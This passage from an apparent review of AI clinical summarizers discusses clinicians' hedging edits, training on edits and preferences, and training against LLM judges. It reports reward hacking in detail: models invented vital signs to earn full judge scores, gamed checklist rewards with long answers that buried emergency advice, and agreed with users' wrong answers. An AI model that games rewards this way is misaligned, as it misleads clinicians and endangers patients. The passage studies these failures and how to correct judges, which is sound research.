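| Wording they put in its place | 342,000 | 10,381 | 3.0 |
| New text they inserted | 2,524,000 | 77,981 | 3.1 |

The rate of hedging barely changed, and it fell slightly, from about 5.5 to 5.3 hedges per 100 words, in the 9,891 sections that had a hedge in the replaced text before or after editing. The scores for certainty have the same weakness. The list contained 386 terms that express doubt and only 46 that express confidence, so adding almost any text was more likely to make a section look less certain than more certain.

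Many of the terms counted as hedging may not have expressed doubt about a diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues list the ten most common swaps of one hedging term for another, and eight of them involve "or" or "if". Either word can express doubt, but neither does in phrases like "return if the cough gets worse" and "take with food or milk".

The other two swaps are better evidence for the expertise view. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times and to "possible" 20 times. The opposite changes, from either word to "likely", did not make the list, so each occurred no more than 19 times. Length cannot explain replacing one word with another. But there were only 91 of these swaps in a very large collection of notes, and a few cautious clinicians could have made most of them.

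The analysis also leaves out most of the changes clinicians made to the drafts. They reworded 52,542 sentences but deleted 216,199, and the paired comparison does not count hedges in the deleted ones. If a clinician removed the sentence "Embolism cannot be excluded", the loss would not appear in the results. Zhou and colleagues left deletions out because people delete sentences for many reasons, including repetition and style. That is sensible, but it means nobody can tell from the published figures whether the signed notes expressed more or less doubt than the drafts.

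In sections where clinicians changed the hedging, the direction also varied by specialty. On average, dermatologists and rheumatologists shifted the wording furthest toward doubt, while urologists and endocrinologists shifted it toward certainty. The shift toward doubt was larger for one scribe than for the other, perhaps because its drafts sounded more confident. A single model trained on everyone's edits could write notes that endocrinologists find too tentative and dermatologists find too confident.

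The study is good evidence against the claim that clinicians generally want doubt removed. If they did, their edits would probably leave fewer hedges per 100 words and change "possible" to "likely" more often than the reverse. The study does not show that they want more doubt, either. The simplest reading is that clinicians who rewrite a passage hedge about as often as the scribe did.

### Writers and readers may want different things

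Doctors may show different preferences when they edit notes than when they rate them. A doctor who edits a note is its author, remembers having been unsure, and will be responsible if the note turns out to be wrong. Someone who chooses between two drafts is more like a reader, who may want to know what to do next. The same doctor could add "possible" to their own note but choose the more definite of two anonymous drafts. Zhou and colleagues collected no ratings, so they could not test this.

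Radiology offers a rough comparison, because radiologists write reports mainly for other physicians. Radiologists complain about how much they hedge. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, admits that almost all radiologists sometimes avoid committing themselves, and quotes a spoof news story about a "master radiologist" who raises every known disorder as a possible explanation for a scan. *The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide to writing reports, notes that referring physicians dislike vague reports. It also cites evidence that defensive hedging does not protect radiologists from liability. However, clinicians in an earlier study cited by Zhou and colleagues saw phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection.

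Clinicians can dislike vague wording and still want a report to express doubt. In *Radiology report*, a survey of referring physicians, 75.7% preferred conclusions that listed different diagnostic possibilities. The guide also distinguishes evasive wording from appropriate uncertainty. "Possible pneumonia, cannot exclude embolism" names two conditions and suggests what to test for, whereas "clinical correlation required" leaves the reader to work that out.

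A simple rating cannot separate a clinician's objection to vague wording from an objection to stated doubt. If clinicians mark down a draft because its hedges are vague, a model trained on those ratings may learn to avoid all hedges. Edits should be more useful, because a clinician who changes "abnormality of uncertain significance" to "possible pneumonia" has shown that the problem was vagueness.

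In *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) taught radiologists at a hospital in Karachi to use more definite language. Phrases expressing a degree of certainty fell from about 2.1 per report to 0.9 after the first session, and stood at 1.1 after a second. The researchers present this as an improvement, but they only counted phrases and did not check whether the more confident reports were right. A developer could make the same mistake by treating a drop in hedging as evidence that a summarizer had improved.

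### Whether a lost hedge changes a decision

Some of the clearest evidence that wording matters is a 2017 study by Rosenkrantz of how people perceive the language of radiology reports. The likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% when a report said "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% when it said "benign cyst". Zafar and colleagues cite the study in arguing against hedging, and treat the extra scans as a drawback of uncertain language. But if the radiologist really had not excluded a tumor, a summary that shortened the first phrase to the second would remove the reason for a scan that the patient might need.

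Unnecessary doubt also has drawbacks. Hwang, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Factors contributing to uncertainty in paediatric abdominal ultrasound reports*, studied children who had abdominal ultrasounds in an emergency department. According to Zafar and colleagues, the children with uncertain reports were more likely to have a CT scan as well and stayed longer. Some of them probably had conditions that were harder to diagnose, so clearer wording would not have prevented every extra CT scan.

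Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how AI summaries could lead to the same harm. A clinician judged that 14 of the 24 added diagnoses in the reviewed sample did express unsupported doubt. Seven of the 14 reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The summarizing models had kept the hedge faithfully, but the error was already in the record. If preference training made AI scribes add cautious diagnoses that the doctor never considered, later summaries could repeat them.

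A large study of real patients supports the opposite concern, that a confident label discourages a necessary test. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 visits to Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure and an embolism can both cause breathlessness. A nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the physician saw the patient, and 4.1% of these entries mentioned heart failure.

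| After adjustment for differences between patients | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to the test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians were about a third less likely to test patients for embolism when the entry mentioned heart failure. Yet embolisms were about as common in both groups over the next 30 days, which suggests that physicians found some of them later. Ly and colleagues attribute the reduced testing to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on early information.

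This resembles the invented case of the woman with the cough, since a plausible diagnosis in the record seems to have drawn attention away from a clot. But nobody assigned the entries at random. Patients whose entry mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure on average, and they may have described their symptoms to the physician in the same terms they used with the nurse. All of the patients also did have heart failure. The study shows what may happen when a record names one explanation and not another, which is slightly different from removing "possible" from a diagnosis.

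A smaller study assigned the wording at random, with weaker results. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question*, gave medical interns in the Netherlands six fictional referral letters. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a wrong one, and two described only the main complaint. The interns listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses for the letters without a suggestion, 1.52 when the suggestion was correct and 1.42 when it was wrong.

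Suggestions narrowed what the interns considered, as the anchoring explanation predicts. But a wrong suggestion did not make them less accurate or more confident. The main analysis included only 39 interns, too few to rule out a modest effect. Staal and colleagues also think beginners may reason more deliberately than experienced doctors and so be harder to mislead. An experienced doctor reading a chart summary between patients also has less time to notice that something does not fit.

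These studies make it plausible that losing a hedge can delay or prevent a test, but none of them compared a faithful AI summary with a version that sounded more certain. Du and colleagues plan to study whether such changes affect clinicians' decisions. Until someone has studied this, the number of hedges a summarizer drops is only a rough guide to the harm it could do. Dropping "possible" from a diagnosis may not matter if a blood test will settle the question within the hour, but nobody may order a scan if the summary leaves out "cannot exclude embolism".

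## What happens when models learn from clinicians' choices and edits

No published study seems to have tested the erosion view directly by counting a clinical summarizer's errors before and after training on clinicians' ratings or choices. In the closest studies, researchers either trained models on physicians' choices without counting errors or measured errors after training on something else. In the most informative of these, Jeong and colleagues trained models on simulated edits. The models' summaries included more of what clinicians wanted, but also more made-up information.

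### Training on physicians' choices

*Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the direct test. The researchers trained Llama 2, an open model that is now very old, to imitate notes written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The model then wrote sets of three drafts from 147 scripted conversations between doctors and patients. Physicians picked the best and worst draft in each set and corrected errors, and the researchers used the resulting pairs for two rounds of DPO.

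The physicians said that inaccurate or invented information was the most common problem in the first drafts. Two of the three thought it was less common after one round of DPO. This is slight evidence against the view that tuning to clinicians' preferences makes summaries less faithful, but it is only their impression, since nobody counted the errors. The physicians had also corrected the drafts, so the model was learning from their fact-checking as well as their preferences.

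In a final blinded test on 40 conversations, three physicians rated the trained model's notes as slightly more ready for real use than physicians' notes, but slightly less accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may tolerate small inaccuracies in a note that needs less editing. If so, a developer who trained on readiness scores would reward some inaccurate notes. But the difference in readiness was only about 0.1 points out of 5 in the part of the note covering diagnosis and treatment. One physician also judged that none of the trained model's imperfect notes would cause harm.

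Other studies trained models on preferences that did not come from clinicians. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine*, treated GPT-4's summaries as preferred and Llama 2's as rejected, then had GPT-4 grade the results. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) used edits simulated by GPT models. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) reports hallucination counts, which Wang and colleagues' study does not, but its preference pairs came from software that detects hallucinations.

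Training can also raise clinicians' ratings while introducing new fabrications. In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a small model to rewrite intensive care nurses' notes. GPT wrote all the preferred versions, and experts checked them. On a scale from 0 to 100, experts' average ratings rose from 65.2 to 79.6 for accuracy and from 62.8 to 77.3 for completeness.

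But in one example in the paper, a nurse had recorded only that a patient's oxygen setting was reduced to 50%. The trained model wrote that it fell "from 60% to 50%" and invented starting values for two other ventilator settings. The untrained model also made mistakes with this note, but it didn't invent any starting values. We can't tell from one example how often this happened, and Fan and colleagues report that training removed most of the other fabrications they had found.

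### Treating every edit as a correction

Edits are easier to collect than choices because clinicians make them anyway. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, studied 215 AI-generated notes from ten physicians using an early Abridge product. Doctors and scribes had edited the notes in their ordinary work, with no special instructions. The researchers trained a small model on 70 of these notes and used the rest for development and testing.

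Their method compares each draft with its edited version word by word. Training makes the model less likely to produce words the user deleted and more likely to produce words the user kept or added. In one example, a doctor asks about chest pain and the patient answers, "Not really. No." The draft says only "chest pain", and the user changes it to "Denies chest pain." A developer would want a model to learn from that edit.

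After training, the model's notes shared more medical concepts with the edited notes than did those of a model trained on the edited text alone, scoring 62.1 out of 100 compared with 61.0. Mixing in older training data raised the 62.1 to 63.4. Yao and colleagues also tried DPO on a different small model, where it did slightly worse than their own method. They think this is because DPO penalizes the whole rejected draft, even though most of its words also appear in the edited version.

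These scores treat the edited note as the right answer. If the doctor added an oxygen reading that nobody had said aloud, a model would earn credit for guessing it. If the doctor didn't notice that the stopped apixaban was missing, a model that also left it out would not be penalized. The method also treats unedited text as verified, though users may not have checked it.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They could not tell whether a user was fixing an error or following a personal preference, and they say developers would need to separate the two. Three years later, Jeong and colleagues objected to the assumption that every edit is suitable for training.

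### Why edits add unsupported facts

The finding that more than 45% of edited notes contain an unsupported edit is an estimate. Jeong and colleagues had data from 30,000 real encounters in more than 50 specialties, and studied the assessment and plan section of each note. A language model flagged unsupported edits in 57% of the notes. One of the researchers reviewed 20 notes and found the flags were right in 80% of cases. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%.

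Only 20 notes were checked, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 54%. It could be higher still if the language model missed some unsupported edits.

Many of these edits are probably correct, since the clinician may be adding something from the examination or an unrecorded conversation with a colleague. But as with the oxygen reading earlier, the model can learn only that notes of this kind tend to contain such facts.

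To decide which edits a model should learn from, Jeong and colleagues classify them in three ways:

- **Clinical or non-clinical:** whether the edit changes the medical content or only the format and style.
- **Grounded or ungrounded:** whether the model's input supports a clinical edit.
- **Global or personal:** whether most clinicians would make the edit or it reflects local or individual habits.

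The table applies these categories to possible edits to a draft about the woman with the cough.

| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | Global? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "stopped apixaban 2 weeks ago", which she said | Yes, restores an omission | Yes | Yes |
| Add "oxygen saturation 91%", which the doctor read silently | Yes, adds a finding | No | Probably |
| Delete a remark about how the cough affects her sleep | Yes, condenses | Hard to say | Depends on the clinician |
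| Change "cannot exclude embolism" to "embolism unlikely" | Yes, changes confidence | No, unless the doctor said so | Depends on the clinician |
| Turn the paragraph into bullet points | No | Does not apply | No |

As in the audits, deletions are harder to judge than additions, because you can't tell from the transcript whether the note needs the remark about sleep.

### What happened when models learned from every edit

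Real clinicians' edits are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them. They used 5,821 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public research database of hospital records. Three small open models used the notes from each stay to draft a "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened in the hospital. A larger model, GPT-5.5, then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary the patient's clinician had written.

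Nurse practitioners reviewed a sample of 25 simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable. But they judged each edit separately, so the review could not show whether clinicians would have made so many changes to a draft.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train each small model to write the edited version from the patient's notes. They scored the results with MEDCON, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the medical terms in a summary match those in the clinician's own. They first removed unsupported details from the clinicians' summaries so that models wouldn't be rewarded for guessing them. To measure accuracy, they used an item from the PDSQI-9, a questionnaire designed for AI summaries. The item rates from 1 to 5 how well a summary agrees with the patient's notes.

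| Model | Match with clinician's terms | Accuracy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 | 193 → 351 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 | 109 → 280 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 | 257 → 499 |

All three models wrote more like the clinicians but became less accurate. Their summaries also became much longer and left out less. Qwen's summaries covered 33% of the details in the clinician's summary, up from 17%, and Gemma's coverage improved by about the same amount. In this experiment, the harm was fabrication rather than the omissions you would expect from the erosion view.

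A small human review gave the same result as the automated measures. For ten admissions, nurse practitioners compared summaries written before and after training, without knowing which was which. They judged the untrained model's summary better grounded in eight cases and the trained model's in two. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the review would be weak evidence without the automated measures.

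The problem also occurred when the researchers trained the same models on summaries that clinicians had written from scratch. All three measures of support in the notes fell for every model. A developer could therefore cause the same harm by fine-tuning on ordinary human-written summaries, even without feedback on AI drafts.

This result also complicates the expertise view. The models usefully learned to cover more of the details that clinicians include, but they also learned to include facts that only someone with the clinician's knowledge could supply. Using editors with better clinical judgment would not solve this problem.

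### Filtering out the unsupported edits

Jeong and colleagues undo the unsupported edits before training. GPT-5.5 reads the draft, the edited version and the patient's notes, then lists and classifies each edit. For each unsupported edit, the filter removes what was added, restores what was deleted, or puts the original wording back. The summarization model then trains on the result. In the case of the cough, the training text would include the restored apixaban but not the oxygen reading.

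These were the results for Qwen, with accuracy on the same scale from 1 to 5:

| Training | Average words | Clinician's details covered | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | 17.4% | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| On all edits | 280 | 33.1% | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| On filtered edits | 220 | 32.5% | 88.0% | 3.32 |

The filter kept nearly all of the improvement in coverage and recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the human review, summaries from models trained on filtered edits were better grounded than the untrained models' in three cases, about equal in six and worse in one. Unsupported edits therefore seem to have caused most of the loss in accuracy and little of the improvement in coverage.

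The percentages slightly overstate the filter's benefit because the summaries were also longer. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, the model trained on all edits made about six times as many unsupported claims per summary as the untrained model, and the model trained on filtered edits made more than twice as many. The filtered-edit model also included about twice as much supported information, which may be a good trade, but a clinician checking its summaries would have more errors to find.

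The filter also needs to catch nearly everything. The researchers tested this by undoing only some of the edits that GPT-5.5 had marked as unsupported:

| Unsupported edits undone | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.94 |
| 30% | 2.21 |
| 50% | 2.40 |
| 75% | 2.72 |
| 100% | 3.32 |

Jeong and colleagues point out that accuracy improved at every step, so even an imperfect filter helps. But over 40% of the total improvement came from undoing the last quarter of the edits, so a filter that missed one unsupported edit in four would lose much of the benefit.

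GPT-5.5's judgments about whether the notes supported an edit agreed with clinicians' in only 75% to 80% of cases, depending on which model had written the draft. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify and undo the edits instead, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85. Gemma did better, and with either filter it was more accurate after training than before.

A stricter filter also removed edits that GPT-5.5 classified as personal. Qwen and Llama wrote better-grounded summaries with this filter than with the first, but their match with clinicians' summaries improved less. In the human review, the summaries were better grounded than the untrained models' in five cases and worse in four. This is a poor test of whether personal edits are harmful, because GPT-5.5 could hardly identify them. Its labels of edits as global or personal matched nurse practitioners' in only 13 of 25 cases,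 about as often as guessing would.

### How the simulated edits differ from real ones

The experiment is good evidence that unsupported edits can teach a model to fabricate, but weaker evidence of how much this happens with real edits. It covered one section of one kind of document, and the models were much smaller than those now available. The same large model simulated the edits and, in the main experiment, filtered them. MIMIC-III may also lack some of the notes that clinicians had at the time, so some edits that looked unsupported may have had a source.

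The simulated edits were also very heavy, nearly tripling the average length of Qwen's drafts in the training data from 107 words to 305. In Yao and colleagues' data, real users changed about 6% of the text on average. Those notes came from short visits, and hospital summaries may need more editing, but the difference is large enough to matter. A model that learned from lighter edits might invent less and would probably be less wordy.

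Real edits may even make notes shorter. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compares ambient scribes' drafts with clinicians' final notes and finds that both everyday and clinical terms became less common on average. Some of the lost terms were probably repetitions, but a model trained on such edits could learn to leave things out, and the simulation was poorly designed to detect omissions.

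GPT-5.5, which simulated the clinician, was told to add every detail that appeared only in the real clinician's summary. It could delete a detail that appeared only in the draft if the detail was redundant, trivial or wordy, but it had to keep meaningful findings. The simulated clinician therefore never cut an important fact to shorten a note, so it is unsurprising that the trained models wrote longer summaries that covered more. The experiment did not test whether real clinicians' cuts would teach a model to omit important facts.

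The study with simulated edits also provides almost no evidence about hedging. Changes of confidence made up only 1.0% to 1.3% of GPT-5.5's editing decisions. None of the main measures specifically tracked certainty, so a model trained on these edits could have become more or less tentative without anyone noticing. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in real edits but didn't train a model on those edits.

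The researchers also did not train on choices between drafts. If both drafts contain only information from the source, a clinician's choice can't introduce an outside fact as an edit can. Training on choices could still reward a draft that happens to guess such a fact correctly, or one that omits something the clinician has forgotten. The two methods therefore share some risks, but evidence about one does not reliably show the effects of the other.

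Real edits also come from clinicians with very different editing habits. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts*, 175 moderate editors removed an average of about 19 more clinical terms than they added, while 28 heavy editors removed an average of 142 more than they added. If all of them edited the same number of notes, the 28 would account for more of the lost clinical terms than the other 175 combined. A developer who pooled everyone's edits could end up training the model largely on the habits of a small minority.

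## What happens when models are trained to satisfy automated judges

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that give medical advice. Each training run produced 153,600 answers, and each needed a score on a checklist of about 30 items. A physician who spent one minute per answer would have needed 2,560 hours to score one run. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge for the scoring and use experts' time to test and correct the judge.

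The usual test of an automated judge compares its scores with experts' scores on a sample of ordinary drafts. This test can miss a rare fault that the judge scores too highly, and training to satisfy the judge then makes that fault common. If one draft in 64 contains invented vital signs (such as blood pressure or pulse), experts who review eight drafts have only about a 12% chance of seeing at least one.

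### A judge that rewarded complete notes

Dandapanthula and colleagues, five of whom worked or interned at Abridge, tested this with visit notes. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote the notes from transcripts in ACI-Bench, a public collection of doctor-patient conversations. A somewhat larger model, Qwen3-8B, judged them, giving each note 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine elements, including the history, vital signs and plan, for a maximum of 18. The judge could see the transcript, but the checklist covered only whether the note documented each element and included no deduction for invented information.

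In one conversation, the doctor says only that the patient's vital signs "look completely normal". A model trained to satisfy this judge wrote a note listing a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, a breathing rate of 16, a temperature of 98.6°F and an oxygen saturation of 98%. The judge gave the note 18 out of 18. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model that the researchers used in place of physicians, rated the note's quality at 0.5 out of 1 and counted six invented values and 12 other unsupported claims.

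The researchers tried to correct the judge before the main training. They gave another strong model eight notes, with the judge's scores and GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings, and told it to rewrite the checklist to fix the disagreements. In one version of the experiment, the eight notes were ordinary drafts from the untrained model. In the other, the researchers chose notes more likely to expose the judge's errors.

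They then trained the note-writing model with DPO. For each of 16 conversations, the corrected judge scored 16 drafts, and the researchers paired the two best with the two worst. They ran the procedure three times and tested the trained models on 16 other conversations. The table shows the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs and the notes' average quality as rated by GPT-5.6 Terra.

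| Training updates | Invented vital signs, judge corrected with ordinary notes | Quality | Invented vital signs, judge corrected with targeted notes | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.5% | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 0.589 | 2.1% | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 0.563 | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Correcting the judge with ordinary notes helped little. After 64 updates, 15 of 64 notes had three or more invented vital signs in a single run with no correction, compared with 13 of 64 in the matching run with ordinary notes and none with targeted notes.

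A developer who watched only the original judge's completeness score would have seen it rise steadily from 0.830 to 0.875 while the notes got worse. A check after 32 updates would also have found nothing wrong. How much the notes worsened is uncertain, because one of the three runs produced 26 of the 38 badly fabricated notes. But in all three runs, the final model fabricated more and wrote lower-quality notes than the untrained model.

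The targeted correction prevented this harm, but the notes' quality ended at 0.658, too close to the original 0.651 to count as an improvement.

The rewritten checklists help explain the difference. In one run, even the checklist based on ordinary notes included a warning against crediting invented vital signs. But it generally limited a section with a false claim to one point, while a note with no vital signs got zero, so inventing them could still raise the score. The checklist based on targeted notes gave zero for any fabricated set of numbers and barred the judge from deducting points for leaving out something the conversation never provided.

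### Finding the drafts that a judge overrates

The researchers call their way of choosing the targeted notes "envelope sampling". It has six steps:

1. Train a trial copy of the model against the uncorrected judge, so that it learns to write whatever the judge overrates.
2. Have the trial copy write a batch of notes, and calculate how likely it was to write each one.
3. Keep or discard each note at random, with a better chance of keeping the less likely ones.
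4. Have experts rate a few of the notes that remain.
5. Use their disagreements with the judge to correct it.
6. Discard the trial copy and train the original model against the corrected judge.

The third step has a formula behind it. For each possible note, the researchers ask how common it could become after training if the judge's errors stayed within a set limit. Rare notes have the most room to become more common, so they get more weight. If s is the probability that the trial copy writes a particular note, and c is the largest weight allowed, then in the simplest case:

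weight = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / c)

The chance of keeping the note is its weight divided by c. With c = 10, a note that makes up half of the trial copy's output has an 18% chance of being kept, and one that makes up 1% has a 92% chance.

The weighting step matters when a judge has several blind spots. In a simulation, the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. The trial copy concentrated on the one with the highest score, so labeling the copy's output without weighting corrected only that error, whereas weighting brought all four bad outputs into the labeling.

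For the clinical notes, however, the weighting made little difference. When the researchers skipped it and labeled the trial copy's notes directly, one of 192 final notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with four of 192 with the weighting and 29 of 192 with ordinary notes. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first step, which any developer could copy by training a model against the judge and having experts look at the result before trusting it.

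Labeling more ordinary drafts can be a poor substitute for envelope sampling. In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training against the judge and 37.7% afterward. Correcting the judge with 256 ordinary labels lowered the error rate only to about 33%, while using 256 labels from envelope sampling lowered it to 2.1%.

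The main result also held for an older set of models, although the researchers ran that test only once. Training against the uncorrected judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 0.81% to 22.12%. Correcting the judge with ordinary notes reduced that share only to 17.38%, while correcting it with targeted notes reduced it to 0.19%. But even after the targeted notes fixed the judge's worst error, 65.3% of the model's notes contained some substantive fabrication, compared with 71.9% before training.

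No physician rated any of these notes. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the ratings used to correct the judge and also scored the final notes, so the quality scores partly measure how well the notes were tuned to that model's ratings. The counts of invented vital signs are more trustworthy because they depend only on whether a number appears in the transcript. A hospital could use clinicians for the fourth step, but they would need to check the notes against the transcript.

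### When trivia outscores an emergency

Training can go wrong even when a judge applies every item on its checklist correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B to answer patients' questions. A judge checked each answer against a checklist written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria it met. The study didn't test summaries, so it can't show whether such training makes them less faithful, but developers could easily score summaries with the same kind of checklist.

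One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its checklist has 32 criteria worth 233 points. The table uses three of the criteria to compare three imaginary answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
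| Describes whiplash or neck strain as a common injury | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Total if points add up** | | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total if all three must hold** | | 0 | 0 | 25 |

When the points for the three criteria are added together, answer B beats answer A by repeating what the patient said and naming a common injury, even though it never says what would make this an emergency. If an answer must meet all three criteria to earn any credit, B earns nothing for the two easy ones because it leaves out the warning signs.

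The researchers found the same weakness in the real reward before they trained anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without explaining it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

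After training, the researchers tested the model on HealthBench, a public benchmark of health conversations. Its score on checklists like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One was that any advice to seek emergency care be clear enough not to get lost in the text.

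DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, checked whether the answers met the physicians' criteria. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, close to the average physician's 0.65, so it was a reasonable substitute for a physician.

The researchers then changed the reward in several ways and trained the model again.

| How the reward worked | Physicians' criteria | Checklist score |
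|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that void them | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length was not the main problem. Requiring criteria to be met together recovered up to 38% of the loss, but so did asking the judge for one overall score. The benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from any particular way of grouping them.

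Even the best of these models remained well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. One reason is that the scoring still adds the groups' points together. For the car accident question, the final method has four groups, and the one about recognizing an emergency is worth 59 points. An answer that fails that group can still earn the other 174 points, or 75% of the total.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal but attributed it more to what checklists leave out. They trained a model on medical questions, then had three leading models compare its answers with the untrained model's. The three chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklists, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were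 more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

In the checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something in the answer, and only 8.6% was for getting a claim right or leaving out something undesirable. Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

Both explanations have support. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also added one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2 when points were summed, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the rewritten groups. Changing how the points combine and naming the missing quality both helped, but together they did not undo the damage.

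Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a weak judge's verdicts became less reliable during training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three leading models on about 83% of verdicts about the untrained model's answers to medical questions, which a developer might consider acceptable. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training and examined the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit. The three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of those new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

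Stronger and weaker judges made much the same mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. A judge that makes these mistakes might accept "history of blood thinner use" in place of "stopped apixaban 2 weeks ago".

### Rewarding claims that the record supports

Developers can also reward fidelity directly. A model trained this way may learn to say less, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* describes a way to avoid this and tests it on the part of a discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay.

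Llama 3.1 (8B) wrote eight summaries from each set of records. A second model, trained on clinicians' labels, then classified each claim as supported by the records, contradicted by them or not addressed in them. A supported claim added one point to the summary's score, a contradicted claim subtracted three, and an unaddressed claim subtracted half a point. Each claim also added a bonus of a quarter point, for up to 12 claims, and repetition lowered the score.

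Suppose one summary makes four claims, all supported, and another makes 15, of which 14 are supported and one is contradicted. The short summary has a higher share of supported claims, but the long one wins 14 to 5 on the researchers' score. The researchers would not have used these two as a training pair, because they paired summaries only if the numbers of claims differed by six or less.

Even when the claim checker was most confident that the records contradicted a claim, it was right only about 29% of the time. But the researchers used only pairs of summaries with a large difference in score. The preferred summaries averaged 0.5 flagged contradictions and the rejected ones 4.8, so many of the checker's mistakes probably canceled out. The researchers trained the model with DPO on 1,513 pairs and tested it on records from 20 other patients.

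| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims contradicted, according to the same checker | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Claims contradicted, according to GPT-4o | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| Supported claims per summary, according to GPT-4o | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| Average length in characters | 1,855 | 2,159 |

The improvement was much smaller according to GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training. Some of the apparent gain probably came from learning to satisfy the checker, as in the experiments with other judges, but about half the contradictions GPT-4o found did disappear.

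The safer summaries were longer, and readers liked them more. In 100 blinded assessments, two researchers who specialize in clinical text preferred the trained model's summary 51 times and the untrained model's 19 times, with no clear preference in the rest. They also judged the trained model's summary better at keeping medically important information 47 times, and the untrained model's 20 times. These readers were not practicing clinicians, who might have different priorities.

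On 1,000 patients from a newer set of records, the benefit nearly disappeared. The share of claims that GPT-4o judged to be contradicted fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%. The number of claims stayed the same and the summaries became about 2% shorter, so the model had not reduced its errors by leaving information out.

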